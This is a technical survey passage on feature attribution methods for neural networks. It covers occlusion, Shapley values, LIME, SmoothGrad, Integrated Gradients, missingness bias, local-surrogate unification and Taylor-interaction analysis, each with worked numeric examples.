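Black pixels score best when the test also uses black pixels, and the mask-trained copy scores best when the test uses that copy. Retraining a model on incomplete digits also approximates conditional removal, although it looks more neutral. It measures how informative the pixels are rather than how the original network used them. The last column therefore supports using the mask-trained copy to find informative pixels, but it doesn't show that the copy's maps describe the original network better.

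The problem with occlusion and matching regions also appears with the digits. When Covert and colleagues removed one pixel at a time using the mask-trained copy, the score in the last column fell from 3.73 to 0.30. A missing pixel can usually be inferred from its neighbours, so removing it had almost no effect and the map was mostly noise.

The third dataset contained gene measurements from 510 breast cancer patients. A linear classifier used 100 randomly chosen genes to predict each tumour's subtype. Each method ranked these genes by their effect on the loss over the dataset, and Covert and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the top-ranked genes, using from 1 to 20 of them. Ranking by Shapley values with the mask-trained copy gave the most useful genes overall. Scoring each gene on its own did poorly, possibly because this leaves out how genes work together.

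### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to removal is that it tests the network on images it never learned to handle. The matching regions show how this can distort an attribution. Consider another model:

h = x1 + 4·x1·(1 − x2).

On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only images that occur, h matches f = x1, but on the impossible image (1, 0) it gives 5. Independent draws include this image, so the average output with only region 1 visible rises from 1 to 3, and the Shapley values at (1, 1) change from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, −1). The negative attribution comes entirely from the impossible image. An attacker could hide a model's reliance on race or gender by making it behave differently on the unnatural inputs that the explanation method creates.

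Conditional draws give attributions of (0.25, 0.25) for both models. The impossible image does not affect these attributions, but neither does the difference in how the two models calculate their outputs.

Jain and colleagues tested how serious the problem is for photographs. They blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the resulting images. In one example, the network correctly classified the full image as a flatworm, but its prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

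The same thing happened across their 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton", and they changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's new predictions had little to do with the original class.

This bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight different baseline colours and compared the most important patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches agreed hardly more than those of random maps. Blacking out the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions no faster than blacking out random ones. The black patches used in this test may have hidden a real difference, so the result doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was random.

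### Training with masks and dropping patches

One remedy is to include incomplete images in training. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable, and its own LIME maps performed better than random maps and maps from other networks. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its maps may not describe the original network.

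Vision transformers offer another remedy, because they can run on a shorter list of patches, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. Jain and colleagues dropped the hidden patches from the input to ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50. Even with large parts of the image missing, it usually kept its original prediction or gave a related class. Its LIME maps identified patches that mattered more than random ones. Retraining it on incomplete images made little difference. Its maps agreed perfectly across baseline colours, but only because dropping patches doesn't use a baseline colour.

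In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) remove patches inside the attention layers. They set the scores of hidden patches to a large negative number before softmax, which makes the patches' attention weights practically zero. They found that training with random masks was still important for good predictions from partial images. Jain and colleagues mostly checked whether the predicted class changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee compared the probabilities of all classes. The two results may be compatible, because a network can predict the same class while becoming far too confident or too unsure.

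If the original network f had no such training, Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tune a copy g to minimise

average of D(f(x) ‖ g(x_S)),

where x_S contains only the visible patches and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each image, they first choose how many of the 196 patches to show, with every number equally likely, and then choose the patches at random. A perfectly trained copy outputs the average prediction of f over all complete images that fit the visible patches. This is conditional removal, without any need to generate an image.

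The masks used to train the predictor must not depend on the image. Two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, trained one network to choose the visible parts while another learned to predict from them. The choice of parts could then reveal the answer regardless of what those parts contained. A later method, REAL-X, avoids this by first training the predictor on random masks.

Mask training also shares credit between regions, as conditional removal does. In the example with matching regions, a mask-trained copy learns to output 1 when only region 2 is visible and equals 1, so region 2 gets 0.25 even though f ignores it. The copy handles incomplete images well because it has learned to predict what is missing. Dropping patches without further training avoids deliberately changing the model in this way, but the output for a partial image then has no guaranteed meaning.

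### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses several partly masked photographs to support dropping patches. ResNet-50 assigned the photographs to plausible but wrong classes, while vision transformers that dropped the masked patches classified them correctly. A few selected images cannot establish the paper's broader claim that dropping patches causes no missingness bias at all, but the results agree with Jain and colleagues' larger test.

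Blacking out patches, instead of dropping them from the input, can distort even a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. In one scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across scans, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when the researchers avoided covering the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

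They propose a cheap correction called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its final class scores z:

corrected scores = W·z + b.

They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions on masked images match the network's predictions on the full images as closely as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The fitting problem has no false optima, so standard training should find the best correction of this form. The bias depends on how much of the image is missing, so they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. On the brain scans, even a single correction for all rates improved LIME and SHAP maps, as measured by whether the highlighted patches alone preserved the original prediction.

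Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. That fits their results, but MCal can work only if the final scores still contain the relevant information. If black patches make the network give identical scores to a scan with a visible tumour and a healthy scan, no adjustment of those scores can separate them. The number of values in the correction also grows quickly with the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a full matrix and vector would contain 1,001,000 numbers, and they recommend a simpler matrix in such cases to avoid overfitting.

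## Explanation as a local approximation of the model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) unify eight methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. These include gradient methods, which Covert and colleagues' removal framework leaves out, and LIME and KernelSHAP, which the modified chain rule leaves out. The paper describes each method as a search for the simple model that best approximates the network on a chosen set of altered inputs, and uses this description to recommend methods for different kinds of data.

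### The common problem

Let f be the network and x the input to explain. An altered input combines x with random noise ξ, for example by adding the noise to x or multiplying x by it. The neighbourhood Z is the distribution of the noise, so it determines which altered inputs occur and how often. The explanation is the surrogate g* with the smallest average loss:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

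E stands for the average, G is the class of simple models allowed, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on one altered input. For all eight methods, G contains linear models, and the weights w of the best-fitting one are the attributions.

Han and colleagues require the average loss to be zero exactly when the surrogate matches the network on every altered input. Their two losses are squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching, which compares their slopes with respect to the noise. Functions with the same slopes can differ by a constant, so gradient matching does not determine the surrogate's constant term.

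The remaining two of the eight methods both add random noise to copies of an image. Smilkov and colleagues introduced the first in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to clean up gradient maps, which often look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the second, C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). C-LIME fits a linear surrogate to the noisy copies, whereas LIME fits one to copies with parts hidden.

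The last column of the table gives the attributions for the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2², at (1, 1), with hidden parts set to zero.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | (5, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise (here with standard deviation 0.5) | Gradient matching | (5.5, 4) |
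| C-LIME | The same as SmoothGrad | Squared error | (5.5, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (3.67, 1.33) |
| Gradient × Input | x times a factor between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching | (5, 4) |
| LIME | Copies with hidden parts, weighted by similarity to x | Squared error | (4.33, 1.33) |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with hidden parts, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | (4, 1) |
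| Occlusion | Copies with one part hidden | Squared error on the fall in output | (5, 2) |

The LIME result uses the same weights as before, which halve for every hidden region, and a constant term.

### Deriving SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

For SmoothGrad, the altered input is x + ξ. The surrogate g(ξ) = w·ξ has the same slope w everywhere, so the average loss is

L(w) = E[‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²].

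At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2·E[∇f(x + ξ) − w] = 0, and therefore w = E[∇f(x + ξ)].

This is the average gradient over noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient at x.

In the running example, the slope in x1 at a noisy copy is 3 + 2·(1 + ξ2)². The noise averages zero and its square averages 0.5² = 0.25, so (1 + ξ2)² averages 1.25 and the slope averages 3 + 2·1.25 = 5.5. The slope in x2 is 4·(1 + ξ1)·(1 + ξ2), which averages 4 because the two noise values are independent.

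C-LIME gets the same weights as SmoothGrad from the model's outputs alone. Minimising the squared error gives w = E[f(x + ξ)·ξ]/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise ξ. This equals E[∇f(x + ξ)] by Stein's lemma, a property of the Gaussian distribution. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that the two methods agree on average. In their experiments, SmoothGrad needed fewer noisy copies than C-LIME to give stable results, and less noise helped both methods. C-LIME is still useful when someone can run a model but cannot access its gradients.

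For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, each part xᵢ is multiplied by a factor ξᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of the network's output with respect to that factor is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. The surrogate g(ξ) = Σ wᵢ·ξᵢ has the slope wᵢ, so gradient matching minimises

E[Σᵢ (xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ − wᵢ)²], which gives wᵢ = xᵢ·E[∂f/∂xᵢ].

If all the factors share a single value α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is taken along the straight line from the baseline to x, which gives the formula for Integrated Gradients.

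Han and colleagues use a single number for these factors in their summary of the methods but a vector in their proof. With a single number, there is only one slope to match, so the weights must sum to 5 but can be divided in any way. With a vector of independent factors, the average runs over the whole square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the attributions become (3.67, 1). The derivation works only if the factors are equal to each other in every sample but vary separately when one computes the slopes.

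### Methods that fit loosely or not at all

Occlusion fits the definition only loosely. Its surrogate has one weight for each part, so it can always predict exactly how far the output falls when one part is hidden. For the running function, the weights (5, 2) give zero loss. The definition requires the two models to match when the loss is zero, but with only region 1 visible, the surrogate gives 5 and the network gives 3.

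KernelSHAP meets the definition more directly, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that it fits a surrogate only as a way to compute Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights for that purpose, not to make the surrogate accurate near the input. People who show only the largest few Shapley values also lose local accuracy. In the running example, a surrogate that keeps only region 1 gives 4 at the input instead of 5.

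LRP and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework because they lack implementation invariance, which any method that approximates the function must have. Maps that ignore the sign of the gradient, such as Simonyan and colleagues', don't fit either because they cannot recover a negative weight. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which they group with methods whose attributions can be independent of the model.

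### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear surrogate can't match a curved function everywhere. Han and colleagues measure the unavoidable error by

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x′ in X of ℓ(f, g, 0, x′)],

where X contains all possible inputs. This is the worst-case loss of the best simple model. Their theorem states:

*For any explanation g\* whose loss is at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁ of x, there is another neighbourhood Z₂ in which the maximum loss of g\* is at least d(f, G).*

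The proof constructs Z₂ in three steps:

1. Find the input x′ where g* has its largest loss.
2. Let Z₂ be the straight line from x to x′, with all points equally likely.
3. The maximum loss on this line is at least the loss at x′. That is the worst-case loss of g*, which can't be smaller than the worst-case loss of the best model in G.

The running function shows why no linear surrogate can avoid this. Suppose the only possible inputs are the four images in which each region is either visible or black, and the loss is the absolute error. The outputs for both regions and neither region add up to 5 + 0 = 5, while the outputs for the two single regions add up to 3 + 0 = 3. For any linear surrogate with a constant term, these two sums are equal. Its absolute errors on the four images must therefore total at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more.

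The tangent surrogate at (1, 1), 5·x1 + 4·x2 − 4, has the correct slopes at the input but predicts −4 at the baseline, where f is 0. The Shapley surrogate, 4·z1 + z2, is exact at both the input and the baseline but has the wrong slopes near the input. If x2 falls from 1 to 0.9, the output falls from 5 to 4.62, while the tangent predicts 4.6 and the Shapley surrogate predicts 4.9.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how well a surrogate fits with a weighted version of R²:

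R² = 1 − Σ w·(f − g)² / Σ w·(f − mean of f)²,

where w is now the weight of each altered input. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means that a constant would have fitted better. For the two surrogates, the values are:

| Surrogate | Four images with regions visible or black | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Shapley | 0.89 | 0.75 |

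Each surrogate fits better in one of the two neighbourhoods, so asking which is more accurate has no answer until someone chooses a neighbourhood.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that each explanation fails somewhere, but the failure may be on inputs that nobody cares about. It doesn't show that every method has a neighbourhood in which it beats the others. It also gives no guarantee when f is itself linear, because d(f, G) is then zero. Other impossibility results, for complete methods, place stronger limits on what attributions can reveal.

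A smaller neighbourhood reduces the error without removing it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives an informal lower bound on the error of linear surrogates for smooth, curved functions. The bound is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the neighbourhood's radius. In the running function, lowering x2 by 0.1 gives the tangent an error of 0.02, and lowering it by 0.2 gives an error of 0.08. However, a smaller neighbourhood also means that the explanation covers fewer inputs.

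### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues base their rule on the simplest case, where the network is itself a model in the class G. A good method should then return that model, which they call model recovery. A method satisfies the rule if it recovers the network for at least one noise distribution of the type it uses.

For example, take f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x2 at the input (1, 2). The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights (3, 2). The other five methods return the weights multiplied by the inputs, (3, 4), and so fail the test. The rule then gives different recommendations for different types of input:

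- **Continuous inputs:** use the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input also pass if one leaves out the multiplication by the input, which turns Gradient × Input into the plain gradient.
- **Binary inputs (0 or 1):** use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. Slopes have no meaning here because the inputs cannot change gradually.
- **Other discrete inputs:** design a new method with suitable noise, because none of the eight qualifies.

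Leaving out the multiplication does not fully fix methods that hide parts of a continuous input. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but rises to 1 in between. A method that only switches x between these two values would attribute no effect to x.

Within each type, the user still has to choose the neighbourhood. The rule can also lead to opposite recommendations for the same network and photograph, depending on how the user describes the input. Pixel values are continuous, which favours SmoothGrad, while superpixels that are either visible or hidden are binary, which favours LIME.

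A more basic objection to the rule is that people may not want slopes. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the returns per dollar pass the model recovery test. Gradient × Input fails only because it gives the contributions to the final capital instead, and it gives those correctly. Its failure is a good reason to reject it only for someone who wants to know the weights.

### Experiments on life expectancy and credit

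Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets of continuous numbers. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 records with 20 health, economic and demographic measurements for countries between 2000 and 2015, and the task is to predict life expectancy. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 measurements each, and the task is to predict whether the applicant made payments without falling 90 days behind.

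For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic model and three small neural networks with eight units per hidden layer:

| Model | Life expectancy: test error (mean squared, in units of 10⁻⁵) | Credit: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 9.80 | 74% |
| Network with 3 hidden layers | 8.23 | 75% |
| Network with 5 hidden layers | 8.11 | 75% |
| Network with 8 hidden layers | 8.20 | 75% |

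They explained 100 randomly chosen test predictions for each model with every method except C-LIME. Methods that sample altered inputs used 1,000 of them.

In the first experiment, Han and colleagues compared the Captum library's standard version of each method with a surrogate fitted by their formula. The two versions gave very similar attributions. The gradient and SmoothGrad also resembled each other, as did the five methods that multiply by the input or hide parts of it. These results confirm the derivations in practice. They also held back 20% of the altered inputs to test each surrogate, a precaution against overfitting that they had not found in existing LIME software.

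The second experiment explained the linear and logistic models, for which model recovery is possible. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other five methods gave the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the theory predicts.

The third experiment altered the inputs that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When Han and colleagues replaced these inputs with zero, the five methods that multiply by the input or hide parts of it did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Similarly, in Covert and colleagues' digit tests, explanations based on black pixels scored best when the test also used black pixels.

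This reversal has a simpler cause than the no-free-lunch theorem, which Han and colleagues say it illustrates. They report the same pattern for the linear models, where the theorem doesn't apply. In a linear model, setting input i to zero changes the output by wᵢ·xᵢ, while adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise. Contributions therefore score better on the first test and slopes on the second, even when one surrogate fits the model perfectly everywhere.

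The experiments also provide little evidence about large image classifiers. The networks had only 20 or 24 inputs, and on the credit data they were just one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression.

### Who chooses the neighbourhood

In Han and colleagues' framework, the user chooses the neighbourhood to suit the context. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the neighbourhood as an assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives, not just a matter of distance. One method they discuss, MAPLE, takes its neighbourhood from the training data, using an ensemble of decision trees to identify examples similar to the input.

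The neighbourhood often comes from a default setting. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that SmoothGrad's designers recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, because this gave sharper maps. But sharpness is a poor reason to prefer a neighbourhood, since a map can look sharp without describing the network's behaviour well.

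The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these values and estimates their share at up to 12.62%. In the running example, if 1 is the brightest possible value, half of the noisy values for each region are too bright. Like the black patches in removal methods, these out-of-range values make the explanation depend on inputs the network would never receive.

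The choice matters more when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have different interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation in the context of legal duties to explain automated decisions. Suppose the running function scores loan applications and x2 is a fact the lender would rather not discuss. Without any error in calculation, the lender could report KernelSHAP's (4, 1), which gives x2 a fifth of the total, instead of the gradient's (5, 4), which gives it almost half.

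Outsiders could try to check such explanations by collecting many decisions with their explanations and testing whether they are consistent. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor or group of users needs to do this. A consistency check would not catch the lender above if the lender used KernelSHAP for every applicant. To catch the lender, the applicant needs to know the neighbourhood and have some say in choosing it.

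### What one explanation reveals about a model

Even with a known neighbourhood, it is unclear how much an explanation reveals about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study this by asking which models an explanation rules out. Suppose that someone knows only that the model f belongs to a class F, and then learns its prediction at x. Two sets of models matter:

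- F_predict contains every model in F that gives the same prediction at x as f.
- F_explain contains every model in F_predict that also has the same explanation at x.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, so that it rules out at least one model. It is informative if it also lowers the complexity of the set:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. One draws n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and tosses a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then

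Rₙ(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ)].

A class of functions flexible enough to fit almost any labels has high complexity, while a class containing only one function has zero complexity. The definition excludes explanations that are faithful but empty, such as one that merely repeats the prediction. That explanation depends entirely on the model but rules nothing out.

The main result is that common explanations are informative only if one already knows that the model is simple in some sense:

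| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1 | A function whose slopes are limited in size and in how fast they change |
| SHAP, with hidden parts drawn independently | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The proof for gradients takes the function in F_predict that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around x until its gradient there matches that of f. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside this region, so the fit stays the same and the complexity doesn't fall. The result holds even for functions that stay very close to a straight line but have tiny, steep wiggles.

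A similar argument works for SHAP, although SHAP uses a much larger part of the input space. The SHAP values at x depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can fit the random labels in branches so narrow that they contain no such inputs, so it can still produce any required SHAP values.

Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. A developer can disclose a property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its slopes change. Alternatively, the developer can provide a locally stable explanation, which adds a radius r and a number δ to the attributions and guarantees that

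‖explanation at y − explanation at z‖ ≤ δ·‖y − z‖

for all inputs y and z within distance r of x. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for all differentiable functions with slopes of limited size. Without the guarantee, the limit on the slopes is not enough.

Explanations that describe a whole region can be informative without assuming a simple model. One example is a rule without exceptions, such as "every input with x1 above 0.8 gets this label". Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, use regions for a different reason. They argue that LIME and Shapley values can fail to identify locally important inputs even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are independent. Their method, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where the same inputs matter and computes attributions within each region.

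Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless they come with such extra information. This seems right if an auditor wants to predict a model's outputs for other people. But an explanation that is "not informative" can still be true and useful. In the running example, occlusion shows that blacking out region 1 lowers the output from 5 to 0, which is a fact about one altered image even if a sufficiently flexible model could give any output for the next one.

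The results also don't directly cover a network of fixed size. If such a network has smooth units and bounded weights, its slopes can change only at a bounded rate, although the bound may be very large. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals and that nobody knows which bounds are low enough to be useful.

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the slopes of the running function change by at most about 6.5 per unit of distance. Given this limit, the prediction of 5 and the gradient (5, 4) at (1, 1), the output at (1, 0.9) must be within about 0.03 of 4.6. For the baseline (0, 0), the same calculation shows only that the output lies between about −10.5 and 2.5.

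## Splitting a prediction into separate and joint effects of its inputs

Occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all rank region 1 first in the running function, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2², but give it scores of 5, 4 and 3.67 respectively. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain such differences by splitting the output into effects of single inputs and joint effects of several inputs. They then work out how much of each effect a method assigns to each input.

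Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room from three objects, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 3·book + 2·book·desk·lamp.

The book adds 3 by itself. The other 2 appears only when all three objects are present, so it is a joint effect of the three. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, which gives the book 3 + 2/3, while occlusion assigns all of it to the book, which gives 3 + 2.

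### Expanding the model around the baseline

A real network does not come as a neat sum, so Deng and colleagues rewrite it as a Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of powers of the distance from one point. They choose the baseline b as that point:

f(x) = f(b) + Σ I(κ), with

I(κ) = [1/(κ₁!·…·κₙ!)] · D_κ f(b) · (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ · … · (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ.

Here κ is a list of exponents, one for each input. D_κ f(b) is the derivative of f at the baseline, taken κ₁ times in x₁, κ₂ times in x₂ and so on. A term involves only the inputs whose exponents are above zero, which allows two kinds of sum:

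- The **separate effect** ψ(i) adds up all terms that involve input i and no other.
- The **joint effect** J(S) adds up all terms that involve every input in the set S and no other.

The output is then f(b) plus all separate and joint effects.

At the baseline (0, 0), only two derivatives of the running function are nonzero. The first derivative in x1 is 3, which gives the term 3·x1. The derivative once in x1 and twice in x2 is 4, and dividing it by 1!·2! gives the term 2·x1·x2². At (1, 1), region 1 therefore has a separate effect of 3, region 2 has none, and the two regions have a joint effect of 2.

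### The Harsanyi dividend

One can also find these effects without any derivatives. The Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced to game theory in 1963, measures what a group of players achieves beyond the achievements of all smaller groups within it:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T), summed over all sets T within S.

In x_T, the parts in T keep their values and all other parts take their baseline values. For two regions, the formula is the output with both visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In the running example, this is 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2.

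Deng and colleagues prove that the Harsanyi dividend equals the joint effect J(S). Hiding part i makes the factor xᵢ − bᵢ zero, which removes every term that involves i. The output with only the parts in T visible is therefore f(b) plus the effects of all sets within T. The Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers with this property for every T, so the dividend of S must equal J(S).

A joint effect can also be negative, which means the inputs partly duplicate each other. In the saturated network from the section on the chain rule, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the separate effects at (1, 1) are 1 and 1, and the joint effect is −1. Occlusion adds the joint effect to each separate effect, which is why it gave (0, 0).

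An input with n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 separate and joint effects, or 65,535 for an image split into 16 patches. A heat map of that image has only 16 numbers, one per patch, so every method has to combine the effects.

### How each method divides the effects

All the attributions take the form

aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ·ψ(j) + Σ wᵢₛ·J(S),

where the weights w say what fraction of each effect goes to input i. In the running example, all three methods give region 1 its separate effect of 3 in full, so they differ only in how they divide the joint effect of 2:

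- **Occlusion** gives the whole 2 to both regions. The attributions are (3 + 2, 2) = (5, 2).
- **The Shapley value** gives half to each region. As parts join in random order, the joint effect appears when the last member of the set arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. The attributions are (3 + 1, 1) = (4, 1).
- **Integrated Gradients** divides it in proportion to the exponents. In 2·x1·x2² these are 1 and 2, so region 1 gets a third and region 2 gets two thirds. The attributions are (3 + 0.67, 1.33) = (3.67, 1.33).

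The exponents affect Integrated Gradients through the slopes. Differentiating x2² gives a factor of 2 and differentiating x1 gives a factor of 1, and averaging along the straight path keeps this ratio. Removing the square gives the function 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2, which has the same outputs as the original on the four images where each region is either fully visible or black. The Shapley values and occlusion therefore stay the same, but Integrated Gradients changes to (4, 1) because it also depends on the model's outputs when regions are partly visible.

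The table gives the rule for eleven of the fourteen methods. Prediction Difference is a form of occlusion that replaces the hidden part with random values, and Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over random baselines. Deep Taylor is a special case of LRP's α-β rule.

| Method | Separate effects | Joint effect of a set S |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one part | To their own part | In full to every part in S |
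| Occlusion, patches | In full to every pixel in the same patch | In full to every pixel of any patch that overlaps S |
| Prediction Difference | As occlusion of one part, averaged over baselines | As occlusion of one part, averaged over baselines |
| Shapley value | To their own part | Equal shares to the parts in S |
| Integrated Gradients | To their own part | Shares in proportion to the exponents |
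| Expected Gradients | As Integrated Gradients, averaged over baselines | As Integrated Gradients, averaged over baselines |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), within a layer | To their own part | As Integrated Gradients |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel), within a layer | To their own part | If S mixes positive and negative contributions, half to each group, then by exponents |
| DeepSHAP, within a layer | To their own part | As the Shapley value |
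| LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, within a layer | Partly to unrelated inputs | Partly to unrelated inputs |

The other three methods are Gradient × Input, Grad-CAM and ε-LRP (the basic LRP rule). According to Deng and colleagues, these methods use only first-order terms, which contain a single input with an exponent of 1.

### Three principles of fair allocation

Deng and colleagues then propose three principles for a faithful attribution method:

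1. **Low approximation error:** the attributions cover almost all terms of the series.
2. **No allocation to unrelated inputs:** a separate effect goes only to its own input, and a joint effect goes only to the inputs in its set.
3. **Complete allocation:** the shares of each effect add up to that effect.

| Principle | Methods that fail it |
|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient × Input, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM |
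| No allocation to unrelated inputs | Occlusion of patches, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Complete allocation | Occlusion of one part, occlusion of patches, Prediction Difference |

A linear unit shows how Deep Taylor fails. Suppose input 1 contributes 3 to the unit's sum and input 2 contributes −1, so the output is 2. Deep Taylor assigns the whole output to the inputs with positive contributions, so the attributions are (2, 0). Input 1's attribution therefore includes both its own contribution of 3 and input 2's contribution of −1.

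Occlusion does not satisfy complete allocation because it counts a joint effect once for every input involved in it. In the study-room example, it assigns 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp. These add up to 9, but the score is 5.

Six methods pass all three tests: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT. But they can give different numbers. For the running function, any attributions of the form

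(3 + 2w, 2 − 2w)

satisfy the principles, whatever the value of w. The Shapley value has w = 1/2 and Integrated Gradients has w = 1/3. Even w = 10 passes, with attributions of (23, −18), because the principles do not require the shares to lie between 0 and 1. They rule out some methods, but they say nothing about how to divide a joint effect among the inputs that produce it, which is the only point on which the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients disagree here.

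Deng and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not make a method ideal. They suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients tends to give brighter pixels a larger share of the joint effects. Brightness changes the shares only if a joint effect contains several terms with different exponents. For 2·x1·x2², Integrated Gradients splits the output 1 to 2 between x1 and x2 at any brightness. For x1²·x2 + x1·x2², it splits the output equally at (1, 1), but at (2, 1) it gives 3.33 of the output of 6 to x1 and 2.67 to x2, because the term that gives x1 the larger share is now the larger term.

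Deng and colleagues also compared the principles with two existing measures. The first, infidelity, is the average squared error from using the attributions to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. On two small networks trained on handwritten digits, methods that passed all three tests usually had lower infidelity. The second measure is whether the highest-rated pixels fall inside a box drawn around the object. On ImageNet photographs, the methods that passed did slightly better on average. This is modest support for the principles, and they note that a network's reasoning need not match where people see the object.

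### Gradient × Input, Grad-CAM and ε-LRP

The claim to cover fourteen methods is weakest for the three that supposedly use only first-order terms. In the running function, the first-order terms at the baseline are (3, 0), but Gradient × Input gives (5, 4). The proof avoids this mismatch by expanding the function around the input x instead of the baseline. It replaces the network with its tangent at x and treats the terms of that linear function as the attributions. The theorem therefore only restates the formula for Gradient × Input and doesn't show how the method divides the 3 and the 2.

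A direct calculation does answer this question. With a zero baseline, multiplying a term's slope in xᵢ by xᵢ returns the original term κᵢ times. If the series converges, Gradient × Input is therefore

aᵢ = Σ κᵢ·I(κ).

Region 1 gets 3 + 2 = 5, and region 2 gets 2·2 = 4. Gradient × Input fits the general form, but with different weights from those in the theorem. It covers every term but counts the joint effect three times, once for region 1 and twice for region 2, so its error comes from over-allocation, not approximation.

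The theorem for Grad-CAM also concerns a linear model. Grad-CAM treats the class score as a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, and the proof divides up that sum before Grad-CAM drops negative values. If the network only averages the maps and adds them up after its last convolutional layer, the linear model and the network are the same. Otherwise, the theorem does not cover joint effects in the later layers.

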